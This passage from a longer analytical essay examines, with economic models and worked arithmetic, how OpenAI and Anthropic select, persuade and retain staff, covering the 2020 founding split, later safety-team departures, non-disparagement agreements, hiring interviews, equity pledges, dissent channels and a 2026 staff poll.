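Hirschman would probably not have taken that happiness as proof that they had chosen well. He argued that emigrants give up so much to leave that they feel a strong need to like the new country, and the old one "will appear more abominable than ever". He also expected them to be slow to admit doubts about the new country. If he is right, the founders' later descriptions of OpenAI are harsher than their views while they worked there, and the effort of leaving may have made them less critical of Anthropic. We then can't assume that they will resist Anthropic's influence because they resisted OpenAI's.

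### When a disagreement produces a rival

Hirschman's distinction doesn't by itself predict who will leave. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, tried to work this out for employees who found a rival firm in the same industry. (A journal published the final version in 2010.)

In the model, a company has to choose a strategy x, and nobody knows the best strategy, θ. The company is worth A − (x − θ)², so its value falls with the square of the distance between x and θ. Each manager sees different evidence and forms a different estimate of θ. The company adopts the average of these estimates, weighted by each manager's influence over decisions.

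Let Δ be the gap between a manager's own estimate and the company's strategy. He thinks the company is wasting Δ² of its value by not listening to him. If organising a new company costs k, he leaves once Δ² reaches k.

Suppose strategies are scored from 0 (reckless) to 10 (extremely cautious). A head of research thinks the best strategy is 8, and all his colleagues think it is 2. If he has 10% of the influence, the company chooses 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6, which is 5.4 below his preference. Measured as the square of that gap, his disagreement is about 29. He leaves if the burden of starting a new company, measured on the same scale, is smaller than that, say 16.

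His employer could keep him by convincing him that 8 is too high, or by giving him more influence. If his share of the influence is w, the company's strategy is 2 + 6w and his disagreement is 6(1 − w). The square of his disagreement falls below 16 once w is larger than one third. Amodei was in effect demanding a larger w when he set his conditions for staying, which included a safety veto. After refusing, Altman could still have tried to persuade Amodei, but by then Amodei didn't trust him.

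In this model, seniority has two opposite effects on the decision to leave. A senior manager has more influence, so the company's strategy is closer to what he wants and he has less to gain by leaving. But he also finds it easier to attract money and staff, which lowers k. The most likely founder of a rival is therefore someone whose reputation is larger than his say over the decisions he cares about. This fits Amodei in 2020 fairly well, since he had enormous influence over how OpenAI built its models but much less over how it sold them.

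Klepper and Thompson also let colleagues influence one another in their model. The managers tell each other their estimates, and if they all knew how good everyone's evidence was, they would end up agreeing completely and nobody would leave. To get any disagreement, the economists had to assume that one manager has better information and the others can't recognise this, so he gives his evidence more weight than they give it.

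Other economists, and Klepper and Thompson in earlier work, modelled disagreement by assuming instead that managers are overconfident. In the better-information version, Amodei would have seen a danger that Altman couldn't assess, while in the overconfidence version he would have overrated his own judgement. He leaves in both versions, so the exit shows that OpenAI failed to persuade him, but not whether he should have been persuaded.

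### Cars, chips and AI labs

The economists compared their model with the history of several industries. Successful firms spawned more rivals than weak ones, and departures became more common around the time a firm changed hands or, in semiconductors, hired a chief executive from outside. The founders were often top managers or engineers, and they could rarely pay for the new firm themselves. At Olds Motor Works, an early American carmaker, the head of sales and the chief engineer left in 1906 after the owners withdrew support at the last minute for a car the two men had proposed. Fairchild Semiconductor, controlled by a distant parent company, spawned 24 rivals, including Intel, which Fairchild's head and its head of research founded in 1968.

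OpenAI in 2020 looks similar. It had just built the best language model in the world, Altman had taken over its leadership after Musk left, and Microsoft had recently become its main investor. An economist who knew nothing about AI safety might have guessed that some senior staff would leave and seek outside funding.

These case studies have a weakness that also affects accounts of Anthropic. Klepper and Thompson chose leading spinoffs and relied partly on their founders' testimony. Founders like to say they left for an idea, and successful founders have more opportunities to tell their stories. The case studies omit dissidents who stayed and changed their minds.

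Anthropic also differs from most of these examples. The carmakers and chip engineers usually left because their employer wouldn't back a product they believed in, whereas OpenAI had backed Amodei's main technical idea with more computing power than almost anyone had ever used. *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) describes a pattern that may fit better, in which employees have often left to continue with old ideas that their employer was abandoning. Amodei believed that OpenAI was drifting away from its founding promise to work free of commercial pressure. If he was right, his exit shows that he didn't follow his employer's latest change of direction, but he could have accepted everything before it.

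The model also leaves out how a departure changes the company, which safety researchers care about. In the example above, the company's caution falls from 2.6 to 2 as soon as the head of research leaves, because only his colleagues' opinions now count. A carmaker's engineer can ignore this, or even welcome it if his old employer is now a weaker competitor, but someone who fears a catastrophe has to count it as a reason to stay. Amodei's group left anyway, which suggests that they expected to do more good outside or thought they had very little influence left to lose.

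In 2020 the founders were planning a 50-person lab, and few people in that position would have predicted a trillion-dollar company. The Chinese site TMTPost put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026, but that wealth doesn't show what they expected when they left OpenAI.

### Christiano, Leike and Brundage

Paul Christiano had as much in common with Amodei as almost anyone. They had helped develop RLHF together, and when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that both men were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Christiano also left OpenAI, at the end of January 2021, but he founded the Alignment Research Center instead of joining Anthropic. At first he was the nonprofit's only member, and he worked on theory.

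Christiano had shared an employer, a house and a funder with Amodei, yet he reached a different conclusion about what to do next. His choice partly reflects the research he preferred. His theoretical work needed little funding beyond a salary, whereas Anthropic's founders wanted to experiment on large models. But his choice also shows that someone could take AI risk seriously, know OpenAI from the inside and leave without starting another frontier lab.

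Jan Leike joined OpenAI in January 2021, just after the split, to lead its work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Hao writes that the growing AI safety community added to Anthropic's staff "just as it restocked OpenAI's Safety clan". OpenAI therefore replaced some of the doubters it had lost with people who joined despite having heard about the quarrel.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, stayed at OpenAI. In 2019 he wrote that its new capped-profit company had worried him at first, because the nonprofit was part of what had attracted him to OpenAI. He said he had "since come around about the idea" because the details reassured him and because so many colleagues had already raised the same concerns.

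Brundage's case shows how an employer can influence an individual researcher. He arrived at OpenAI with one view of commercial investment and adopted another after spending time there. He may have been right to change his mind, since one of his reasons had nothing to do with pleasing anyone. His other, more curious reason was that he found his colleagues' worry comforting, because he took it as a sign that OpenAI's culture was healthy. If Amodei's group were among those colleagues, some of the people whose worry reassured him left the following year.

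He remained until October 2024. Although he had been persuaded on one question in 2019, he did not come to agree with OpenAI on everything. When he resigned, he wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He also warned his colleagues against groupthink.

### The departures of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return and threatening to leave. Altman came back within days. The most successful threat of exit in the company's history therefore supported its chief executive. The 91% signature rate is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because many signatories owned equity that might have become worthless, few wanted to be the colleague who refused, and at least one later had second thoughts.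 Some of the people most likely to refuse had also already left OpenAI, and had been working at Anthropic for almost three years.

Over the next six months Sutskever, Leike and at least five other safety researchers left, not all by choice. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who disputes its account of why. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

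Leike's case is the closest to Amodei's, because both men argued from senior positions, obtained promises and got less from them than they expected. Leike led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

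Sutskever's case is harder to interpret. In 2020 he thought Amodei's demands were unfair, but three years later he helped dismiss Altman. His trust in Altman shrank the longer they worked together, which is the opposite of what the convergence claim predicts. In his farewell he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, but that public statement, like Amodei's warm farewell, is poor evidence of what he believed.

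OpenAI's standard exit papers asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed, and that the company would change the papers. Anthropic's founders had negotiated a promise that bound both sides, while ordinary employees without lawyers or a team behind them got one that bound only the employee.

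Leaving had also become easier in another respect. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. In 2020, a dissatisfied safety researcher who wanted to keep working with frontier models under different leaders had to choose among very few employers or help found a new one, but by 2024 she needed only a job offer. In Klepper and Thompson's terms, Amodei's group incurred k once and made leaving easier for everyone after them. The later departures may therefore reflect easier exits as well as stronger disagreement.

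All this makes it hard to dismiss the 2020 split as the product of one difficult man's feuds. Several people with different managers, jobs and loyalties also worked at OpenAI for years and ended up opposing its leaders. But the people who left are easy to find because they made announcements and reporters called them. People who gradually stop worrying about the company's direction don't announce it, and they would be easy to overlook without Brundage's 2019 remark.

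### What a split does to the averages

A survey taken after people leave a lab can be misleading. Suppose ten researchers rate how cautious their lab should be, from 0 to 10, and answer 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 8, 8 and 9. The three who gave the highest ratings then leave to found their own lab. The average rating among those who remain is 3, down from 4.6, even if nobody has changed their mind.

| | Researchers | Average rating | Variance |
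|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, before the split | 10 | 4.6 | 6.44 |
| Old lab, after the split | 7 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| New lab | 3 | 8.3 | 0.22 |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out opinions are. The variance within the two labs, weighted by lab size, is now 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.47. The variance between them is 0.7 × (3 − 4.6)² + 0.3 × (8.33 − 4.6)² = 5.97. The two add up to the original 6.44 because nobody changed their mind.

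Someone who surveyed both labs a month later would find that a researcher's employer accounted for 93% of the variation in opinion. This was because people with different opinions had sorted themselves into different labs, not because each lab had taught its staff what to think. Attrition at the old lab and selection at the new one made each uniform in opinion.

The survey also could not rule out persuasion, because the table would be the same if two of the researchers who now answer 3 had answered 8 when the old lab hired them. Only a record of what people believed when they arrived could distinguish the two explanations.

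The effect on OpenAI's whole staff was smaller than in the example, where 30% of the researchers leave, but it may have been almost as large among the people who wrote the GPT-3 paper.

Years in a lab don't always bring researchers round to its leaders' views. One clear exception is enough to show this, and OpenAI has produced a good many. The claim that years in a lab usually have this effect is much harder to refute. For example, if 60 people had joined OpenAI with doubts about building AGI as a commercial business, and 48 of them had lost those doubts by 2020, the company would have persuaded four out of five doubters. That rate would alarm anyone who relies on safety researchers to speak up, yet the other twelve could still have resigned that December and founded a rival.

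## How does Anthropic pass its views on to the people it hires?

Anthropic's seven founders had argued about AI together for years before they started the company, so they had little need to shape one another's views. Most of Anthropic's employees joined long after the split and know OpenAI under Altman mainly from other people's accounts. Anthropic is now an employer too, and its influence on its employees' views deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's.

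### From 160 employees to 5,300

Anthropic had about 160 employees in the summer of 2023. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported fewer than 200 in late 2023 and about 2,300 by December 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, gives a figure of about 5,300 by 30 September 2026.

At most 200 of those 5,300 people, or 4%, were there in late 2023. At least 3,000, or 57%, arrived after the start of December 2025, and the true share must be higher because some earlier staff have left.

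Dario Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic's early staff shared an understanding of what AI could become. Now that so many people are arriving, he said, "we have to impart that understanding". By his account, Anthropic could at first rely on selection, because the people who joined already agreed, but now it also has to influence new staff. He was talking about what the technology can do, which a company can teach partly by showing people its models. It is a harder question whether new staff also absorb the idea that Anthropic should be the one building them.

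### Hiring for the mission

Selection starts before anyone applies. In her interview with Kahn, Daniela Amodei compared Anthropic to umami, saying that it has a distinct flavour and that the company and the people who love that flavour are drawn to each other. Applicants can learn what the company is like in advance. Anthropic's *Join the team*, a 2025 version of its careers page, describes shaping the future of AI as "a responsibility and a privilege", and the application forms include a question about why candidates want to work there.

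Every candidate also has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Interviewers ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remember a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script.

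Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews "since day one", but two former employees told Axios that the question about the stock is newer. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, have mentioned it since 2025. Anthropic may have added it because its shares had become so valuable. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

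Asking applicants whether they care more about the mission than about money is an unreliable test, because they know which answer will get them the job and its pay. Suppose 1,000 equally able people apply, of whom 300 really would accept worthless stock. If interviewers pass 90% of those 300 and 30% of the other 700, they let through 270 sincere candidates and 210 others, so 56% of those who pass are sincere. But if the others learn what to say and 80% of them pass, the sincere share falls to 270 out of 830, or 33%, which is barely above the 30% expected from choosing at random.

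Candidates can easily learn what to say in Anthropic's interviews. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, Axios reports. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* suggests a free alternative, encouraging applicants to ask Claude what the company values in candidates, though they can't use it in live interviews unless told otherwise. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy if their stock were worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If they were right, the interview penalised at least one candidate for being frank. Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay may be a better filter, because a candidate can't fake accepting a lower offer.

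The question also tests for a narrower view than concern about AI. It describes a future in which Anthropic's leaders notice the danger in time and stop, and applicants who find that believable have already accepted an important part of the company's framing. People who think nobody should train frontier models could happily let the stock go to zero, but they probably wouldn't apply.

Interviews may also have some influence on candidates' views. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that students who went through an embarrassing initiation rated a dull discussion group more highly than students who got in easily. Candidates who have prepared for weeks and told an interviewer that the mission matters more to them than their savings have a similar reason to decide that the effort was worthwhile. But an interview isn't much like an embarrassing initiation,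 and interviews probably work mostly by selecting people who already share Anthropic's views.

### Amodei's talks and posts

Dario Amodei influences staff mainly through an address to the whole company called a "Dario Vision Quest", in which he explains the mission and the reasons for decisions on strategy and policy. He told Patel in 2026 that he gives one every two weeks, working from a three- or four-page document, and takes questions afterwards. He also writes at length on Slack, and estimated that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on Anthropic's culture.

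Few chief executives explain themselves to their staff this often. Employees are likely to move towards his views, especially on subjects they know little about, such as chip exports or the plans of rival labs. This is influence, though people do nothing wrong by changing their minds after hearing good reasons. Measuring it would require asking new employees the same questions before their first Vision Quest and again a year later, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who went to work elsewhere.

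Some of what Dario Amodei writes is uncomfortable for the company. In 2025 Wired published a Slack message about his reluctant decision to seek funding from Persian Gulf states. In a line that Kahn quotes, he called "No bad person should ever profit from our success" a difficult principle for a business to follow. He admitted the moral drawback and asked his staff to accept it. An employee who objects has to answer an argument that already includes the objection, which is harder than answering a bland press release. Altman could have defended the Microsoft deal in much the same way in 2019.

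Amodei's most notorious post was about OpenAI. He wrote it to all employees on Slack on 27 February 2026, after OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had failed to reach. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and "an example of who they really are", and described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies" and "gaslighting". The post leaked the following week. Amodei then apologised publicly for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

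The apology is hard to accept as entirely sincere, because he had been writing similar things about Altman in his private notes since he worked at OpenAI. He may have regretted the wording more than the judgement. Altman has also attacked Anthropic. Goldman reports that he called an Anthropic Super Bowl campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak".

The post probably had more effect on employees' opinion of OpenAI than on their opinion of AI. Few of them could check its claims about Altman against their own experience, and the claims came from their boss, who had been collecting grievances against Altman for years. Such a post makes a job at OpenAI less attractive and makes Anthropic's compromises look small by comparison.

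### "Race to the top" and "healthy alternative"

One of Anthropic's stated company values is to ignite "a race to the top on safety." Amodei hopes that if a successful lab adopts a good safety practice and customers, employees or officials reward it, its rivals will have to follow. This would be the reverse of a race to the bottom, in which companies drop precautions because cautious firms lose customers to careless ones. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the idea was to push other companies to do the right thing by setting an example.

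This framing gives almost everyone at Anthropic a moral reason to do their job well. A lab that nobody buys from sets no example, so on this view a salesperson who wins a customer from OpenAI is contributing to safety. The claim is convenient, though it could still be true. It is also hard to test as usually stated, which is a bigger problem. Supporters can say that the race to the top is working if rivals copy Anthropic, and that the world needs a careful lab even more if they don't. A fair test would name a practice in advance, set a date by which rivals should have adopted it, and include some evidence that they wouldn't have done so anyway.

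The Decoder reports, from Hagey's investigation, that people at Anthropic also compare OpenAI to the tobacco industry and see their own company as a "healthier alternative". The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because tobacco companies spent decades denying that their products were dangerous, whereas Altman has often warned in public about the dangers of AI. It's also risky for Anthropic, because tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes as the healthier choice, and smokers gained little or nothing by switching.

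Both phrases encourage employees to compare Anthropic with its competitors. Someone who asks whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI will usually like the answer better than someone who asks whether either company should be building these systems. The founders came to the first comparison on their own when they left OpenAI, but a new employee may start from it, in which case the framing influences their views. However, people who already thought this way are also the most likely to apply, and Hagey's reporting doesn't show which employees did so before they joined.

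### Daily work

People also learn what a company believes from the tasks it gives them. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, told Kahn that the company would make a version of Claude for a particular profession only if the work helped solve some difficult aspect of general intelligence or sped up progress towards superhuman AI. Claude for Financial Services qualified because financial models require many steps of reasoning. An engineer who joined to improve Claude's work with spreadsheets therefore learns that Anthropic sees the work as a step towards superhuman AI and wants to get there faster.

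Much of the safety work is also useful to customers. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, described teams that remove papers on dangerous viruses from Claude's training data, try to provoke harmful answers, and investigate suspicious users. Businesses want a model that won't leak secrets or help criminals, and Dario Amodei speaks of "synergies" between safety and sales. Anthropic claimed in its draft prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, to have a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture in which frontier capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing".

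A truth-seeking culture would have to leave room for the possibility that safety and commercial growth aren't compatible. The two goals will seem to fit together to someone who spends every day on work that makes Claude both safer and easier to sell. They conflict mainly over whether to train or release a more powerful model at all, and few employees take part in those decisions. One would expect this daily work to make staff more optimistic about combining safety with growth, but the only evidence for that effect is descriptions of how the work is organised.

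It would help to know how much computing power Anthropic's safety researchers get. The company doesn't appear to have made a public promise like the one OpenAI made to Leike's team, so its researchers have no number to hold it to.

Safety teams influence releases through Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous the company's models have become. They test a model for dangerous abilities and report the results. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" then made the final decision. Two founders, first McCandlish and then Kaplan, have held that office. Amodei, who had asked for a safety veto at OpenAI, was Anthropic's chief executive, and the policy gave no such veto to a team outside the leadership.

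Specialisation can also produce agreement without persuading anyone. In 2024 Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, discussed the company in an online forum thread, *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. A commenter there worried that technical staff would respond to doubts about Anthropic's lobbying by telling themselves that policy was complicated and deferring to Amodei and Clark. Nanda had similarly said that he found some of their public comments on regulation disappointing, but that policy was not his area. Deferring to experts is usually sensible, but if outsiders expect Anthropic's researchers to quit or speak up when the company misbehaves, the researchers have to watch the parts of the company where misbehaviour is most likely.

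### Equity and giving pledges

Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity, and for years it has matched their pledges of shares to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch report that the company adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every one pledged by newer employees. The early terms covered up to half of an employee's equity, and the terms from 2025 cover up to a quarter. For a grant worth $1 million, the largest matched pledge is therefore $500,000 under the early terms and $250,000 under the later ones.

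| | Early terms | Terms from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Anthropic adds | $1,500,000 | $250,000 |
| Charities receive | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Employee keeps | $500,000 | $750,000 |

The early terms were nearly worthless except to people who wanted to give money away, for whom they were excellent. They therefore selected for altruists, probably better than any interview question could, because accepting them meant giving up money. The newer terms select more weakly. About half of the employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), and the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave $4 billion to a founder with a $20 billion stake.

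Equity can also change what people believe. The economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a lawsuit, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to predict the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted more than defendants, and the gap was much larger when people knew their role before they read the file. Anthropic's employees likewise have a stake in the company before they see most of the evidence about whether it does more good than harm.

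Giving the shares away only partly solves this problem. An employee on the early terms who has pledged half her grant has less to gain personally from a rising share price, but her chosen charities gain four dollars for every dollar her pledged shares rise in value. If she cares more about those charities than about more money for herself, the pledge could strengthen her wish to see Anthropic grow.

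UA.News also cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add a further $53 billion, depending on the share price and on whether people keep their promises. Much of this will probably go to effective altruism groups and AI safety research. Friends and funders outside OpenAI had helped Amodei's group resist it. But in a few years, a safety researcher who wants to criticise Anthropic may find that its employees fund many of the organisations that could hire her.

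Money can make it easier to leave, too. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone with $2 million takes less of a financial risk by disagreeing with a manager. But the offer helped only people who had joined by the spring of 2023, and they were the most likely to share the founders' views already.

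### The non-disparagement agreements

In 2024, weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, outsiders on the forum LessWrong, including Habryka, accused Anthropic of silencing former staff too. Nanda confirmed that when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there, he signed an agreement in which he and the company promised not to disparage each other and to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. He had no equity to lose and received a cash payment, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him.

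McCandlish replied for Anthropic that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had later decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that everyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on that point. "Unclear" poorly described the clause Nanda had signed. When critics objected, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement.

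Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign, while a person leaving Anthropic risked a severance payment they hadn't yet earned. Such clauses are common in severance agreements, and at least one former employee has said that Anthropic never asked him to sign one. But Anthropic made its practice harder to discover by asking people to conceal the agreement itself, whereas OpenAI's clause came to light once someone who had refused to sign talked about it. Anthropic began to change its terms only after the OpenAI scandal, and explained them publicly only after outsiders had asked.

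Agreements of this kind leave the signer's own views unchanged, but they make attrition more effective because current staff and people thinking of joining never hear why a critic left. The criticism they missed in Nanda's case was fairly mild. After Anthropic released him from his agreement, he wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company and might go back, but worried that it was pushing the frontier forward and worsening the race without explaining itself properly. People with harsher opinions may have been less willing to ask for a release.

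### Channels for dissent

Anthropic has an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee explained in 2024 how it worked:

1. The person writes a report on a website run by an outside firm, which they can reach from a private computer or after they have left the company.
2. The site gives them a random password, so they can log in again to answer questions and follow the case.
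3. The report goes to the responsible scaling officer, who at the time was McCandlish.
4. Anyone who doesn't trust that officer can send the report to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei.

This is much better than nothing, and OpenAI's staff had no obvious equivalent in 2020. But both recipients were founders, and a complaint about the chief executive would have gone to his business partner or his sister. When readers pointed this out, the employee said he would suggest adding another board member. The reporting line also covers only breaches of the policy, so someone who thinks the policy itself is bad can't use it to object.

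Staff raise disagreements of that kind through the ordinary channels. The same employee said he would normally post a worry in a Slack channel that colleagues could read, that people occasionally did so, and that he was confident Anthropic would welcome more serious concerns too. He was writing about his own employer on a public forum, but his account is more believable because he volunteered details and conceded a weakness. Staff can also raise disagreements during the questions after each Vision Quest. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause exists.

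The share sale also gave employees a formal vote. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a limited set of matters. According to thezvi, the number of votes each person gets depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Early employees therefore have the most weight, because they had the best terms for donation matching. On thezvi's reading, the employees and founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. The vote could therefore help the founders overcome an outside check. It would restrain the founders only if they needed the employees' votes and the employees refused.

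These channels lack a public record of success. OpenAI's staff reportedly stopped the countries plan, and Clark kept GPT-3 from Kanye West. No similar story about Anthropic's staff changing an important decision has become well known. They may have changed several and kept quiet about it, since a company that handles dissent well has fewer angry former employees to talk to reporters. An outsider can't tell such a company from one where nobody objects.

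### Which channels still work at 5,300 people?

Daniela Amodei told Kahn that it helps to have all seven founders still at the company, because they look after its culture in different departments. Anthropic had one founder for every 23 employees in the summer of 2023, and one for about every 760 by September 2026. Dario Amodei has discovered a five-person team that he didn't know Anthropic had. Most new employees hear what the company stands for from a manager and a few colleagues, many of whom also arrived recently.

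The culture interview has the same problem, since Anthropic needs far more interviewers than the early staff could supply. A recent hire can ask the suggested questions, but may find it harder to tell a sincere answer from a rehearsed one. Vision Quests are easier to scale, because Amodei can address 5,000 people with no more effort than 50. But he can't answer 5,000 people's questions, so staff have less chance to argue with him. Writing frankly on Slack gets riskier with every new reader, as he learned from the leaks of 2025 and 2026, and a chief executive who expects to be quoted will start to write more cautiously, as other chief executives do.

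Equity works at a company of any size, and it influences staff more as the company becomes more valuable. But it gives people a reason to want Anthropic to succeed whatever they think about safety, so it could produce staff who repeat the mission but care mainly about the share price. Amodei apparently fears this about his newer employees.

Growth has mixed effects on dissent. In a company of 160, a critic could talk to a founder over lunch, but an anonymous report might have revealed who she was, because only a few people knew the facts. In a company of 5,300, she is much harder to identify, but also much less likely to know anyone who can change the decision she objects to.

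## Do Anthropic's employees agree with the company?

Anthropic's staff hear the company's reasoning often and at length, but outsiders rarely hear what they think of it. An employee might share Anthropic's forecast that very powerful AI is close, and its fear that such AI could be catastrophic, without accepting that a careful company should therefore build it. There is good evidence about whether employees share the forecast, some about whether they share the fear, and very little about whether they accept the conclusion.

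### A poll of 1,334 employees

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff about the future of AI, and 1,334 people, about a quarter of the workforce, replied. That month the polling firm Morning Consult also surveyed 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compares the two groups. The figures below come from that report and two articles about it, NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

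| Belief | Anthropic staff | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will carry out a study by itself by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 (average) | 75% | 28% |

The two groups nearly agree about what AI can do now but disagree sharply about what it will be able to do next year. TecnoAndroid argues that better access to the models can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have made staff rate today's systems more highly. That is a good point, but access might still matter. Someone who has watched several generations of models improve up close may have learned something about the speed of progress that an ordinary user hasn't. Or staff may have applied to Anthropic because they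 already expected rapid progress, or picked up the expectation from colleagues and from Dario Amodei's regular talks.

Americans who resemble Anthropic's staff make a better comparison than the general public. Those who work in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and those among them who use AI regularly expect 40%. That last figure is 12 points above the 28% for all workers, which closes about a quarter of the 47-point gap with Anthropic's staff, at 75%. Selection, influence and differences in the jobs themselves could each account for some of the remaining 35 points. Anthropic has organised much of its work around Claude, which an engineer at a bank may not be free to do.

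A more basic limitation is that Sacher and colleagues were studying expectations about AI and the economy, which don't show whether employees agree with Anthropic. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 might conclude that Anthropic must hurry, or that everyone must stop. The company also ran the staff poll itself, and three-quarters of the workforce either didn't answer or weren't asked.

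### Hubinger, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Leike

Evan Hubinger is one of a few well-known hires who have written about what they believed when they joined. He moved to Anthropic in early 2023, after working at OpenAI and then spending three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He told readers not to infer from the move that his beliefs about AI safety had changed substantially. He accepted the company's main argument, that building cutting-edge models allows better safety research and gives it leverage over other labs, but thought its capabilities work did harm by increasing competition. He found the strategy reasonable overall but was quite uncertain about it.

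Two or more years later, in a comment on the effective altruism forum, Hubinger called Anthropic "very good" and reminded readers that he worked there. Going from "reasonable" to "very good" is the kind of shift that the convergence claim predicts. But he may have seen things inside the company that justified it, and two remarks from different discussions are a crude measure of his opinion. He was still worried about the danger in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

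Holden Karnofsky's views matched the company's before he worked there. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, his announcement that he was leaving Open Philanthropy in 2024, he listed what he would study next: which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to notice them early, and which protective measures they call for. That is close to an outline of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He joined the company in early 2025. But he is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a house with her brother, so he and Anthropic's founders had been able to influence each other for years before the company employed him. This makes it hard to attribute his agreement to selection alone.

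The fullest account is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help write the document that sets out Claude's intended character and values. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that the company probably does more good than harm. He reasons that a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting norms for the industry and studying frightening behaviour in the newest models, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He also feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

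He also has many objections. He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of, which he spent much of a year writing up, depends on good luck or on AI systems finding the solution themselves. He doesn't believe medical or economic benefits currently justify the risk. The only justification he finds viable is that somebody else might build superintelligence anyway.

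That last argument is also the core of Anthropic's framing, and Altman had made a version of it about Google in 2015. A newcomer who rejects most of the company's optimism can therefore arrive already believing the premise its case most depends on. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at a funder that had long supported this kind of thinking about AI, so if Anthropic's staff now agree with him about the race, the company may have had little influence on that agreement.

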